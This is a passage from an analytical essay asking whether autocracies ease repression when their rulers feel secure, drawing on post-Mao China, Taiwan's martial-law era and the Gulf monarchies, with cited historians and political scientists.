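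Some of the people who benefited had been outcasts for two decades. In 1957 the party had labelled more than half a million people "rightists", many of them for criticisms it had invited. Chen reports that almost all lost the label in 1978, but that the party refused to correct the verdicts on 97. It also insisted on the word "correction" instead of "rehabilitation". Deng, who had helped to run the 1957 campaign, maintained that it had been right in principle but had gone too far. Keeping a few verdicts allowed the party to continue claiming this.

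The removal of class labels probably affected more families. During land reform around 1950, officials had classified every rural household, and the labels "landlord" and "rich peasant" passed to children who had never owned any land. A bad label could keep someone out of university, the army or a good marriage. At the end of 1978, more than 4 million rural people still had one of these labels. On 11 January 1979 the party issued its *Resolution of the CCP CC concerning the removal of class-status labels*, which also settled the status of the children. A year later, by the government's count, only about 50,000 still had the labels.

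The party was generous mainly to people it needed. It paid 1.01 billion yuan in back wages to more than 500,000 rehabilitated officials. It also returned about 3 million taels of gold (a tael is a little over an ounce) and frozen bank deposits to former capitalists. When party members complained, it explained that the economy needed these people's skills and energy. Peasants got almost nothing. Fourteen peasants whom the state had branded counter-revolutionaries told the film-maker Xu Xing that local officials had asked them to be patient until the country was better off. Zhejiang province rejected their claims again in 2010.

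Historians who have studied individual cases reach similar conclusions about the party's purpose. Shi (2024), reviewing *Justice after Mao*, a collection edited by Daniel Leese and Amanda Shuman, cites Guoqing Song's finding that rehabilitation remained "an act of discretionary benevolence" that victims had no recognised right to demand. Another contributor, Qin Shao, concludes from interviews in Shanghai that rehabilitation served the party's legitimacy more than justice.

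### Did security come first?

In 1978, nobody outside the Chinese Communist Party could have taken power from it. The army was loyal, China had nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet troops on its northern border, and the United States established full diplomatic relations with China in January 1979. With their rule this secure, the party's leaders could risk experiments. They kept the risk small by holding them in Anhui and Sichuan, which were poor and remote enough that a failure would do little political damage.

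The party's lack of rivals can't by itself explain why it allowed household farming after Mao, because it had no rivals when it banned the practice under him either. In 1961, as the famine was ending, Anhui's leaders let families farm plots under contract. Deng was among those in Beijing willing to tolerate this, but Mao stopped it in 1962.

The party may instead have relaxed repression because it was in trouble. Farm productivity was about 20 percent lower in 1978 than in 1957, and the Cultural Revolution had discredited the party among its own officials. In the *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2025), about his book *The Broken China Dream*, the political scientist describes Deng's strategy as using capitalist tools to save party rule. Leese likewise believes the party confronted its past crimes mainly to stay in power.

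The leaders' caution about Mao supports this reading. In *CCP Ideology, 1976-1980*, Teiwes and Sun (2023) find that Deng and Hua both wanted to move away from the Cultural Revolution, but feared instability if they attacked a leader whom much of the population still worshipped. They reject the usual account of Deng as a reformer fighting Hua, a Maoist. In 1978 Deng promised that the party would never do to Mao what Khrushchev had done to Stalin.

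Many of the leaders had also been victims. Deng had fallen from power three times. Xi Zhongxun, the father of the present leader Xi Jinping, lost his posts in 1962 and did not work again until 1978. Like Stalin's heirs, these men had reason to end a kind of politics that had nearly destroyed them. They also had a more immediate interest, because rehabilitated officials tended to support the leaders who had brought them back. 8964 Museum, an online archive about the protests of 1989, describes how the returning officials strengthened Deng's reformers against Hua. Deng's personal security was therefore at least partly a result of the rehabilitations and can't have been their main cause.

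Hua, who was much less secure, kept punishing people in the meantime. A 1977 party directive ordered officials to suppress anyone who attacked Mao, Hua or the leadership around him. Courts sentenced people in another 33,000 counter-revolutionary cases in 1977 and 1978, a yearly rate less than half that of the Cultural Revolution but still very high. One defendant was Li Jiulian, a factory worker in Jiangxi already serving fifteen years. The state shot her in 1977 for "viciously attacking" Hua, and the next year it executed Zhong Haiyuan, a teacher who had defended her. The authorities cleared both women only when Hua lost power.

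This sequence partly fits the instrumental view, since a weak new leader punished insults that a stronger one might have ignored. But the larger relaxation came about because Mao's methods had made the party poorer, divided and unpopular, and its leaders gave up some coercion to become more secure. That is consistent with the idea that rulers repress to keep power, but the argument about secure rulers requires them to feel secure before they relax repression.

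### Democracy Wall and the Strike Hard campaign

The party did not extend this tolerance to people who wanted to share power. In November 1978 Beijing residents began pasting posters on a wall in the Xidan district. Many used them to demand justice for past persecution, and some to call for democracy. Deng at first told foreign visitors that the posters were permissible. They were useful to him then because many criticized officials who opposed him.

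By March 1979 Deng was stronger and the posters on Democracy Wall had become bolder. Police arrested Wei Jingsheng, an electrician who had warned that Deng might become a new dictator, and a court later sentenced him to fifteen years in prison. The day after the arrest, Deng announced four principles that nobody could question: the socialist road, the dictatorship of the proletariat, party leadership, and Marxism-Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought. Teiwes and Sun explain the speech as a reaction to a feeling within the party that the Third Plenum had gone too far and was causing disorder. Colleagues criticised Hu Yaobang that spring for sympathising with the democracy activists. In December the Beijing city government closed Democracy Wall.

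A much bigger crackdown, which became known as Strike Hard, began in August 1983. Police had recorded 750,000 crimes in 1980, 890,000 in 1981 and 740,000 in 1982, and the number was rising again in early 1983. Even the 1981 figure was less than one crime for every thousand people, but Deng demanded a three-year series of "battles" against criminals.

The government sent arrest quotas to local police, who had trouble filling them with real criminals. Courts imposed death sentences for robbery and sometimes for pimping. In Zhejiang two men appealed against prison terms of five and seven years, and the higher court sentenced them to death instead. The actor Chi Zhiqiang got four years for dancing, watching films and having affairs with relatives of senior officials.

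Estimates of executions vary widely. The CIA's *Crime Crackdown in China* (1984) cites an estimate of 5,000 in the first five months. Dui Hua, a foundation that works on behalf of prisoners in China, cites a mainland publication's figure of 24,000 in 1983 alone. Other accounts give 24,000 for the whole campaign, which ran until January 1987, with most of the executions in the first round.

Most of the victims were not dissidents, although Dui Hua notes that counter-revolutionaries were among the targets. According to the CIA, Hu Yaobang wanted to limit the campaign to common crime, but Deng overruled him. Its analysts thought the leaders saw crime as a sign that they were losing control of society, especially of people under thirty. They also attributed the campaign partly to the puritanism of old men who disliked long hair and dancing. The legal scholar Susan Trevaskes describes the background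 to the campaign as a "state-sponsored moral panic about crime".

Thaxton argues in *Force and Contention in Contemporary China* that when the communes broke up, the party lost the militias and local controls that had kept villagers in place. Poor young people moved to the cities to look for work, and the leaders feared them. The state had stopped supervising farmers' daily labour, but it was now sending police after those who left. Most villagers still gained much more freedom. But decollectivisation contributed to both changes, and counting only the first overstates how far coercion fell.

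### Birth control by force

In 1983, the year household farming became almost universal, the state carried out the most coercive phase of its birth-control programme. In 1979 and 1980 it had begun to limit most couples to one child. By 1983 it required women with one child to have an intrauterine device fitted and couples with two or more children to accept sterilisation. Officials also ordered the abortion of unauthorised pregnancies.

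Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious liberty, puts the totals for 1983 at 20.7 million sterilisations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices, or nearly 53 million procedures in all. The totals don't separate voluntary procedures from forced ones, but rules like these left many couples little choice. Foreign disapproval hardly restrained the government either. In March 1983 a United Nations committee chose Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge, for one of its first two population awards.

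Enforcing birth control did not protect the party from overthrow. If anything, it made enemies in the villages, where families wanted sons to work their new plots and teams usually allotted land by household size. The leaders believed that a smaller population would be richer. This suggests that they wanted to reshape society and were prepared to use force on tens of millions of people who posed no threat to them. One could argue that birth control was still a security measure because prosperity kept the party popular, but by that reasoning no evidence could count against the instrumental view.

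The way the programme ended supports this interpretation. The government loosened the limits in the 2010s, once it began to worry about too few births, and in 2021 it allowed three children and abolished the fines for exceeding the limit. The coercion eased because the goal had changed. It continued against Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the north-western region of Xinjiang, whose births the government still wanted to limit. CECC (2022), the annual report of a US congressional commission on China, describes forced abortions and sterilisations of Uyghurs in the same period.

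### June 1989

Pei calls the 1980s the most open decade in the history of the People's Republic. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang ran the party day to day and tolerated a good deal of argument, but only with the consent of Deng and other veterans. The veterans forced Hu out as party leader in January 1987, after student demonstrations that they thought he had handled too gently.

After Hu died in April 1989, students gathered in Tiananmen Square to mourn him and began protesting against corruption and for political reform. By mid-May as many as a million people were marching in Beijing, and protests had spread to hundreds of cities. Zhao wanted to negotiate, but Deng overruled him and called in the army, which shot its way into the centre of the city on the night of 3 June. The government said fewer than 300 people died, including soldiers. Most outside estimates range from several hundred to a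 few thousand.

Repression returned as soon as the party again faced a serious threat, as the instrumental view predicts. Deng had gone most of the 1980s without killing peaceful demonstrators, and he started when he believed party rule was at stake. The party did not reverse decollectivisation afterwards, presumably because farmers working their own plots had not threatened anyone.

The massacre also shows how little the leaders' own suffering restrained them. Joseph Torigian, who wrote a biography of Xi Zhongxun (*The Party's Interests Come First*, 2025), counts five occasions on which the party persecuted Xi and credits him with a central part in the reforms after Mao (*CLM Insights Interview with Joseph Torigian*, China Leadership Monitor, 2025). Yet Xi opposed household contracting while he ran Guangdong, wanted the party's critics to keep quiet, and went along with the 1989 crackdown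 despite reservations. Torigian explains that men like Xi saw persecution by the party as a test of character, so they became more eager to win back its esteem and did not conclude that it should have less power to persecute.

### Tightening under Xi Jinping

When Xi Jinping became party leader in November 2012, China had the world's second-largest economy, and the government had begun to budget more for domestic security than for its armed forces. No opposition organisation had survived inside the country. If security leads rulers to relax repression, it should have eased at this point.

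Xi Jinping instead increased repression. In July 2015 police detained or questioned about 300 human rights lawyers and activists. From 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang put perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims into internment camps. In 2018 Xi had the constitution changed to remove the limit on presidential terms. The book description of Pei's *The broken China dream* (2026) sums up the result as hard authoritarianism, mass surveillance and one-man rule.

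There is good evidence that the leaders were afraid. Soon after taking office, Xi told officials in a closed speech that the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed because its members lost their convictions and nobody was willing to resist. In April 2013 the leadership circulated a secret directive, Document No. 9, which listed constitutional democracy, civil society and independent journalism among the dangers to the party. These statements were meant for insiders, so they are better evidence of fear than the arrests. The leaders also faced real violence. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and the government blamed separatists from Xinjiang.

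But fear doesn't explain everything Xi has done. Interning so many people went far beyond what the attacks would have justified, even to a nervous government. In 2021 regulators limited children to three hours of online games a week and told broadcasters to keep effeminate men off television. Like the East German campaign against beat music, these rules look more like an attempt to produce a certain kind of citizen than a way to protect the regime.

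Pei's argument challenges the instrumental view more directly. Deng expected the party to keep reforming because it needed growth to justify its rule. In the interview with China Leadership Monitor, Pei argues that once the first reforms had worked and restored the party's legitimacy, its leaders had less reason to attempt harder ones. He sees something similar in foreign policy, where Deng had to be patient because China was weak, whereas its strength now lets Xi follow his ideology. Pei does not apply the argument to repression there, but if it were extended that far, it would mean that a party that relaxed repression to save itself had less reason to keep relaxing it once its rule was secure.

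Another possibility is that the regime was weaker than it looked. Pei attributes part of the growth in the years before Xi to a credit bubble, and Review of Democracy's *Anticipating Autocracies* (2026), a conversation with him, discusses whether party dominance and controlled markets have turned from strengths into weaknesses. Xi also had rivals. Bo Xilai, a popular Politburo member competing for promotion, fell from power in a murder scandal a few months before Xi took over. Corruption was so widespread, Pei notes, that Xi could use investigations to destroy almost any senior official. Deng's rules on terms and collective leadership did not stop him, because nobody outside the party could enforce them.

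Xi kept purging officials even after the removal of his rivals should have made him safer. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that controls the armed forces, whom Xi himself had promoted. Xi may still have felt threatened by his generals. Or, as Boix and Svolik's model would suggest, they may have become too weak to protect one another, so that he could remove them at little risk.

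The leaders probably did feel threatened, so they may still have repressed mainly to keep power. But the prediction that they would stop once they were secure still fails. By 2012 the party had faced no nationwide protest movement for more than twenty years, and it had the money and police to deal with one. If it still did not feel safe enough to relax repression, few autocracies will ever feel safe enough to do so.

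## Taiwan under the Chiangs

The Nationalist Party, or Kuomintang (KMT), lost the Chinese civil war to Mao's Communists and then ruled Taiwan as a dictatorship for almost four decades. It had taken over the island in 1945, after fifty years of Japanese rule. In February 1947 unrest spread across the island after officials confiscated cigarettes from a street seller, and troops from the mainland killed an estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people. The governor declared martial law in May 1949, which moved political cases into military courts, and that December Chiang Kai-shek's defeated government fled to Taiwan. In August 1950 American diplomats reported that the premier had admitted to 15,000 political arrests in 1949 and another 23,000 so far in 1950. Chiang ruled until he died in 1975, and his son Chiang Ching-kuo led the regime until he died in 1988.

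The KMT relaxed repression twice. Executions and mass arrests fell sharply in the mid-1950s under Chiang Kai-shek, who had also presided over the terror. In 1986 and 1987, the KMT tolerated an opposition party and ended martial law under his son Chiang Ching-kuo, who had been running security agencies since 1950. Because both relaxations came under established leaders, Taiwan is a better test of whether autocrats ease repression when they feel secure than the Soviet Union or China, where repression eased only after a dictator died.

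### How far the violence fell

In her dissertation, *Coercive Institutions and State Violence under Authoritarianism*, Greitens (2013) finds that three-quarters of the documented political cases had occurred by 1960, even without counting the killings of 1947, although martial law lasted until 1987. Sentences also shifted from execution towards prison, and the state executed almost nobody in its last two decades of authoritarian rule. She compares 23,000 arrests in early 1950 with 1,345 in the first ten months of 1964, but the only document she cites for the comparison dates from 1950, so the later figure is hard to check.

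The regime arrested and executed fewer people than Western historians long believed. Many repeated the claim that it arrested 90,000 people between 1949 and 1955 and executed more than half of them, but Greitens traces this claim to a single anonymous and inconsistent source. Court records point to about 10,000 trials and 2,000 to 3,000 executions over the whole period. By 2021, a government commission on the dictatorship's abuses had identified 21,257 victims of state violence, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

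Many of the victims came from the regime's own side. Taiwan Insight's *Heterogeneous Memories of the White Terror* (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent were mainlanders who had arrived around 1949, though mainlanders made up 13 or 14 percent of the population. Whole divisions of Chiang's army had defected during the civil war, and he could not reliably check the loyalty of those who followed him to Taiwan. Much of the early terror was therefore a hunt for spies and disloyal officers.

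### Why the police arrested fewer people

Greitens attributes the fall in repression to changes in how Chiang organised his security services. On the mainland he had feared his generals, some of whom kidnapped him in 1936. He kept two intelligence agencies that hated each other, so that neither could combine with the army against him. After 1945 the KMT brought this system to Taiwan, where as many as thirteen security organisations operated in a single city.

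The divided security services had poor information. The KMT replaced many Taiwanese officials with mainlanders, and the Taiwanese share of government posts fell from 55 percent to 22 percent within about a year. Many of the new policemen spoke neither Japanese nor a local dialect. An army colonel later recalled that in 1947 his men opened fire on Taiwanese who didn't understand their questions and kept walking.

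Officers also had reasons to arrest people they knew to be innocent. Rival agencies competed to catch the most spies. From June 1950, an informer received 30 percent of a convicted spy's confiscated property, and those who had pursued the case received another 35 percent. Agents responded by inventing spies, and one fabricated case involved 130 people.

After losing the mainland, Chiang worried more about an uprising than a coup, because many of his rivals were dead or powerless and he had concluded that he lost the war by neglecting the population. He put his son, Chiang Ching-kuo, in charge of rebuilding the security services. Chiang Ching-kuo merged overlapping agencies and ended the worst of the old rivalry by giving one intelligence bureau domestic work and the other operations against the mainland. In 1955 a new National Security Bureau began to coordinate all the agencies. The government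 also cut the rewards for catching spies after the party's own intelligence division complained of forged evidence and entrapment.

At the same time, the KMT drew in local people. Party membership grew from 50,000 to about 280,000 by October 1952, and as many as 57 percent of the members were Taiwanese. The government revived a system of neighbourhood groups that the Japanese had used to make households answer for one another. Everyone had to have at least two associates, who faced one to seven years in prison if that person turned out to be a spy and they had not reported it. By 1979 the Investigation Bureau alone had perhaps 80,000 informers, or one for every 132 adults.

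Better information, which AI might also give a ruler, let the police target individuals and reduced their need to arrest people at random. One example is the case of Lei Chen, a magazine publisher who was helping to found an opposition party. At least eight agencies reported on him for months, and two agents sat outside his office. Chiang Kai-shek chose the timing of his arrest in September 1960 and asked which jail and judge officials had selected. He told them to treat the case as spying, settled the ten-year sentence before the court announced it, and received a guarantee that the appeal would fail. Lei served the full sentence. No one was killed, and Taiwan had no opposition party for another quarter of a century.

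Greitens writes that under such a system citizens "relinquish their privacy, but less often their lives". The relaxation of the 1950s meant fewer killings and arbitrary arrests, while preventive repression grew. Risa Brooks likewise warns against mistaking an absence of violence for an absence of repression in a debate on the book, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26* (Feaver, Brooks and colleagues, 2019).

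### Fear of coups and fear of crowds

Taiwan fits Greitens's claim that fear of coups leads to divided and more violent security services. In the Philippines, Ferdinand Marcos feared a coup when he declared martial law in 1972. He divided his forces, and violence rose under his rule. If Greitens is right, a ruler who feels more threatened by the population may kill fewer people, although greater threat usually goes with more repression.

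Her critics doubt that rulers face a choice this stark. Brooks points out that some communist governments prevented coups by having party officials monitor a unified army. Taiwan did this too, and by 1957 its army had 17,000 political officers, one for every 35 members of the armed forces. No general could hold a post for more than two years. Chiang may have been able to unify his police because he had found another way to control his soldiers. Joseph Wright, another reviewer, cites research suggesting that dictators reorganise their forces when the risk of a coup is low, because threatened officers can strike back. Greitens replies that dictators do it early in their rule, when they are strong enough to get away with it.

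Wright also objects that she says little about how foreign protectors shape a ruler's fears. The omission matters for Taiwan because the United States sent its navy into the Taiwan Strait in June 1950 and signed a defence treaty with Chiang in December 1954. The violence fell just as his regime became safer from invasion, which the instrumental view would predict. He was also becoming safer from rivals, having put Sun Li-jen, a popular general with American friends, under house arrest in 1955. Investigators may also have run short of suspects, since only a limited number of refugees had doubtful pasts.

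American disapproval does not explain this first relaxation well. The violence peaked while Robert Strong, the senior American diplomat in Taipei, was complaining about it, and it fell under a successor who didn't think it harmed American interests. The government commission credits the gradual arrival of independent judges and defence lawyers in the later 1950s. They may have helped ordinary defendants, but they did not restrain Chiang in cases he cared about. ICTJ's *State Repression Framework Outlined* (2021) reports the commission's finding that he intervened in 80 percent of the cases where the military replaced an initial ruling with a harsher punishment.

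Chiang's greater security and better-organised police probably both contributed to the easing of repression. Security helps to explain why he could stop purging his own officers, and the police reorganisation explains how he could keep controlling everyone else with so few executions. He does not seem to have concluded that he could do without the police.

### From Kaohsiung to the end of martial law

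In December 1978 the United States announced that it would recognise the government in Beijing, and Chiang Ching-kuo suspended an election due that month. A year later, a human rights rally held by activists linked to the magazine *Formosa* in the southern port of Kaohsiung ended in clashes with the police. The authorities arrested most of the opposition's leaders, and a military court sentenced eight of them to terms of twelve years to life.

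The arrests did not lead to another terror. *Taiwan*, Chin and Rector's short history of its democracy, describes how Chiang tried to manage the backlash by letting opposition candidates compete in elections in 1980 and 1983. They ran as individuals because the government banned new parties. In September 1986 they founded one anyway, the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), and Chiang chose not to arrest them. The KMT's leaders resolved that October to lift martial law, and it ended in July 1987. According to the official magazine Taiwan Review, Chiang had also removed most restrictions on newspapers, demonstrations and travel to the mainland by the time he died the following January.

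The opening had limits. New parties had to oppose the Chinese Communists and reject independence for Taiwan, according to an article from the time on the government site Taiwan Today. The security services had also remained violent. In 1984 gangsters shot Henry Liu, a Taiwanese American journalist who had mocked the regime, at his home in California. Laflamme writes in *Dictatorial power* that the government first denied involvement and later admitted that its intelligence service had taken part.

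### Conceding from strength

The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong offer the best-known explanation of why the KMT gave way. They argue in *Conceding and Thriving* (Slater and Wong, 2012) that a ruling army that allows democracy has to leave office, while a ruling party only has to hold fair elections, which it may win. A strong party can therefore end its dictatorship without expecting to lose power.

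Slater and Wong name three conditions for a ruling party to reform. The party needs strengths that would survive a fair vote, such as a record of economic growth, a moderate middle class and a capable state. It needs a clear signal that its power has begun to decline, such as a bad election, an economic crisis, protests against its right to rule, or pressure from a foreign patron. And its leader must decide that reform is the better way to hold on. A party at the height of its power sees no reason to take the risk, while one that waits too long will lose the election and may face revenge. Slater and Wong call the opportunity between these points the "bittersweet spot".

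The KMT fits this description well. Taiwan had grown rich under its rule, but the party's electoral dominance began to slip in the early 1980s, even though it was still repressing its opponents and the electoral districts favoured it. It won the first direct presidential election in 1996 under Lee Teng-hui, Chiang Ching-kuo's successor, lost the presidency to the DPP in 2000 and won it back in 2008.

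It is harder to find evidence that the leaders expected to win than evidence that they won. A 1980s article in Taiwan Today attributed the end of martial law to the country's new self-confidence, but a government would say this whatever its motives. The same article admitted that the Communist threat, the official reason for martial law, remained.

The KMT's first concession also carried limited risk, because most members of the national legislature had won their seats on the mainland in the 1940s and held them for life. The DPP could not have taken a majority in 1986 even if it had won every contested seat. Lee's government took a larger risk when it put all the seats up for election in 1991 and 1992, after students had demanded this in mass protests in Taipei.

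### Other pressures on the KMT

Foreign pressure was much stronger in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Taiwan had lost its seat at the United Nations in 1971 and American recognition in 1979, and its defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980. It still needed American weapons, and Chin and Rector stress that a better human rights record was the key to winning congressional support for arms sales. They also cite the view that the fall of Marcos, another American ally, in February 1986 pushed Chiang to move faster.

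But isolation doesn't explain the timing by itself. The KMT responded to losing recognition by immediately suspending an election, and within a year it was arresting the opposition. Dependence on American arms did give the regime more to lose from a violent crackdown, especially after its agents had killed an American citizen in the United States.

Opposition was growing as well. Chin and Rector report 175 social protests in 1983 and 1,172 in 1988, although some of that increase must have come after martial law ended and protest became safer. Holly (2006) gives much of the credit to activists who had risked prison for a generation before they founded the DPP. On the simple instrumental view, this rising threat should have brought more repression, as it did after Kaohsiung. But by 1986, arrests would have angered both the US Congress and voters the KMT needed. Slater and Wong's theory fits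 all this because it counts both protest and foreign pressure among the signals of decline. However, the theory is hard to disprove because almost any trouble could count as a signal.

Chiang Ching-kuo's own choice still mattered. He had the police to arrest the DPP's founders, and another leader in his position might have done so. But he was in his late seventies and seriously ill, and he had said publicly that no member of his family would succeed him. He had little personal power left to protect, so he was free to consider how the KMT would fare without him. His private motives are uncertain, but nothing in his earlier career suggests that he objected to repression in principle.

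### Surviving defeat and being unable to lose

The KMT was secure in the sense that its leaders could expect to survive a loss of control. If they lost an election, they would probably keep their lives and property and have a fair chance of returning to office, so they had less need to use force to prevent defeat. East Germany's rulers had no such prospect, since their state had little reason to exist without their party.

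A ruler whom nobody could remove would be secure in a different sense, and under Slater and Wong's theory he would have no reason to follow the KMT's example. He would never receive the signal of decline that the theory requires, and he would gain nothing from winning a fair vote. He might still let critics speak because they couldn't hurt him, and the theory doesn't rule this out, since it concerns elections. But the KMT stopped jailing its critics partly because it needed votes at home and weapons from abroad, and he would need neither.

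*The Strength to Concede* (Slater and Wong, 2013) applies its argument to Singapore, Malaysia and China, whose ruling parties had not conceded although they were well placed to thrive if they did. Slater and Wong judged Singapore's People's Action Party ideally placed after its mild losses in the 2011 election. The party recovered in the next election, in 2015, and has made no comparable concession since.

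## The Gulf monarchies

Six Arab monarchies line the Persian Gulf: Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Oman. The claim about them is that these long-stable monarchies have used less violence than the Arab world's other autocracies, presumably because their rulers felt safe. None of these rulers ended a great terror, as the Soviet, Spanish and Taiwanese leaders did, so the claim rests on comparing countries with one another. Anything else that sets the Gulf apart, starting with its wealth, could therefore explain the difference.

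The comparison also leaves out the monarchies that failed. Monarchs lost power in six Arab states between 1952 and 1969, including Egypt, Iraq and Libya (Yom and Gause 2012, *Resilient Royals*). The surviving families may look mild partly because revolutions and coups removed the kings who had the most enemies.

### Few killings and little freedom

If the measure is killing, the claim is right. Saddam Hussein's army killed at least 50,000 Iraqi Kurds in 1988. Syria's killed thousands of people in the city of Hama in 1982, and far more across the country after 2011. Egyptian security forces killed more than 800 protesters on a single day in August 2013. No Gulf monarchy has done anything comparable to its own citizens in the same period. (Saudi air raids killed thousands of civilians in Yemen after 2015, but those people did not live under Saudi rule.)

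Oman and Qatar have been among the less repressive of the six Gulf monarchies. When Omanis protested over jobs in 2011, the sultan dismissed ministers and created tens of thousands of government posts. His courts later jailed activists for insulting him, and he pardoned them in 2013. In 2012, a Qatari court sentenced a poet to life in prison for verses about the emir. The emir's son and successor pardoned the poet in 2016.

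The Gulf looks much worse on political freedom. Freedom House's *Kuwait*, part of the American organisation's yearly ratings, gives the country 30 out of 100 for 2025. Saudi Arabia got 9, according to *Freedom House*, a summary by the Saudi rights group Sanad. In recent editions Qatar and Oman have scored about 25, the Emirates 18 and Bahrain 12. Egypt has scored 18, and Algeria and Iraq about 30. By this measure, people in the Gulf are no freer than people in several republics with far bloodier histories.

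Nobody has a reliable count of the Gulf's political prisoners, because the governments don't publish one and jail people who try to compile it. One of the few clues comes from Bahrain, whose king pardoned more than 1,500 prisoners in April 2024. Rights groups classed over 650 of them as political. That is four times as many political prisoners as Kádár's Hungary held in 1977, though Bahrain has less than a tenth as many citizens as Hungary had then.

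### Oil, family and foreign protection

Three explanations for the low death toll recur in the literature. The best known is that a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes, can pay for co-optation on a scale that other states can't afford. Some writers expect AI income to have the same effect. Yom and Gause describe how this worked in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the region. Kuwait announced $3,500 in cash for every citizen and free basic food for a year. Saudi Arabia committed $130 billion to jobs, salaries and development. The richer monarchies also pledged $20 billion to Bahrain and Oman, which had less oil.

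Such payments go further when there are few people to pay. Qatar's rulers had a small, homogeneous citizen population and seldom faced serious conflict with it, so they never needed to build an alliance of different groups. Egypt's rulers, by contrast, had more than 80 million people to satisfy.

But oil money doesn't determine how a ruler will treat his people. *Authoritarian State Building in the Middle East* (Yom, 2011) compares Kuwait with Iran under the Shah, both of which had vast oil incomes in the 1960s. Kuwait's rulers used theirs to tie merchants, tribes and workers to the state, while the Shah paid for an industrial programme that alienated urban workers and undercut his traditional rural allies. Bahrain and Kuwait both ran short of money when oil prices fell in the mid-1980s. Over the following decade, Bahrain's rulers crushed unrest among the country's Shia majority, while Kuwait's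 preferred to negotiate.

The second explanation, which Herb gives in *All in the Family* while criticising the rentier theory, centres on the ruling families. In what he calls a dynastic monarchy, the king's relatives hold the most important posts in the state, usually including the defence and interior ministries. A general then has little chance of carrying out a coup, because princes command the forces he would need. A prince who loses a dispute over the succession can expect a ministry or an income in compensation, so he has a reason to stay loyal. The family can also replace a bad ruler without bringing down the regime, as the Saudi royal family did in 1964.

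This arrangement largely solves what Svolik calls the problem of power-sharing, the danger a dictator faces from his own allies. It may also save lives, since dictators who fear their rivals often become more violent towards the public. But it makes concessions harder. Yom and Gause note that Kuwait's emir could have satisfied many activists by letting parliament name a commoner as prime minister, but that his relatives would not allow it.

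The Gulf's ruling families also had foreign protection, first from Britain and later from the United States, and Saudi Arabia protected its smaller neighbours. Yom and Gause argue that a reliable patron makes repression easier, because the ruler can expect money, troops and little criticism. On the simple instrumental view, such protection should instead reduce repression. Soviet support similarly let Kádár put off a deal over his prisoners.

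### Why Kuwait's rulers bargained

Until 2024 Kuwait had by far the strongest parliament in the Gulf. Under its 1962 constitution, a simple majority of the elected members could remove a minister. Bahrain's lower house needs a two-thirds majority, and the other four monarchies have no such vote. Kuwait's members never voted a minister out, but several ministers resigned because they expected to lose the vote.

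One explanation for Kuwait's strong parliament is that its merchants were rich and independent before oil, while Qatar's were few and weak. *The Origins of Kuwait's National Assembly* (Herb 2016) tests this by adding more cases. In the first decade of the twentieth century, steamers called 34 times at Kuwait, 50 times at Dubai and 65 times at Manama, the capital of Bahrain. All three ports had sizeable merchant classes, and in 1938 merchants in all three demanded a legislative council. Only Kuwait ended up with a strong parliament, so a sizeable merchant class can't have been enough to produce one.

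Yom instead emphasizes Britain's role. When Kuwait's merchants set up their council in 1938 and took control of the budget, British officials ignored the ruler's pleas for help. He closed the council, but then pardoned nearly all the dissidents and courted the Shia minority and poor workers. In Bahrain, Britain imposed martial law in 1938, and British officers led the police who put down strikes and riots in the 1950s. The ruling al-Khalifa family therefore did not need the Shia majority's support. Yom and Gause write that exposure to overthrow might have forced the family to reach out, but that it "felt secure enough without such coalitional sacrifices".

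Herb doubts that Kuwait's bargain dates from the 1930s. After the council closed in 1939, the ruling al-Sabah family took most of the posts in the young state and shut the merchants out. The other Gulf families later copied this system, and Kuwait remained an absolute monarchy for two more decades.

Herb attributes the change to Iraq's claim on Kuwait. Kuwait became independent on 19 June 1961, and within a week Iraq's leader, Abd al-Karim Qasim, declared that it belonged to Iraq. The Soviet Union blocked Kuwait's admission to the United Nations. Kuwait could not defend itself, and its enemies called it a family with an oil field. The emir sent a delegation around the Arab capitals, and in Cairo its merchant members tried to convince Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that Kuwaitis supported their rulers. By August the emir was preparing elections for a convention to write a constitution.

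Kuwait's ruling family turned against the parliament it had created once the danger from Qasim, the Iraqi leader who had claimed Kuwait, passed with his death in a coup in 1963. The interior ministry rigged the vote in at least one district in 1967, and the family closed parliament in 1976 and again in 1986. In the spring of 1990 it held elections for a replacement assembly that had hardly any power. Iraq invaded that August. In exile, the family promised opposition leaders that it would restore the 1962 constitution in return for their support. It kept the promise after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out.

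Yom and Herb disagree about the date, but both find that the al-Sabah bargained when they were weak. Herb's version is more convincing on the parliament, because its openings and closings follow the Iraqi threat so closely. But the threat doesn't explain everything. Abdullah Salim, the emir in 1961, seems to have been a genuine liberal, and he overruled his own son to keep the simple-majority rule. Martin (2020), reviewing Rivka Azoulay's history of the family, reports her argument that Kuwait's rulers brought in groups from the edges of society to balance the merchants.

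Kuwait had both a powerful parliament and a low level of repression, though the two are not the same thing. Foreign danger made its rulers more generous because they needed their citizens to vouch for them. Danger from Iran has the opposite effect on Bahrain's rulers because they suspect their Shia citizens of sympathizing with Iran. A ruler who fears a foreign threat may therefore treat people better if he needs their help and worse if he thinks they might help the enemy.

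### Migrant workers

In 1991, as Kuwait's rulers restored the constitution for citizens, they expelled Palestinian residents or refused to let them return, because Palestinian leaders had sided with Iraq. About 400,000 Palestinians had lived in Kuwait before Iraq's invasion, many of them for decades, and only a few tens of thousands remained.

Foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens among 4.5 million residents, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Freedom House (2026) describes Qatar's noncitizens as having no political rights and few civil liberties. Noncitizens get little of the oil money that pays for co-optation, and no ruler needs their support.

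Most migrant workers in the Gulf work under a sponsorship system called *kafala*. An employer sponsors the worker's visa, and the worker can legally live in the country only while the sponsorship lasts. Traditionally, he needed the employer's consent to change jobs and, in some states, to go home. If he walked out, the employer could report him for absconding, and the police could detain and deport him. Many workers arrive owing a recruiter several months' wages, so deportation can ruin them financially.

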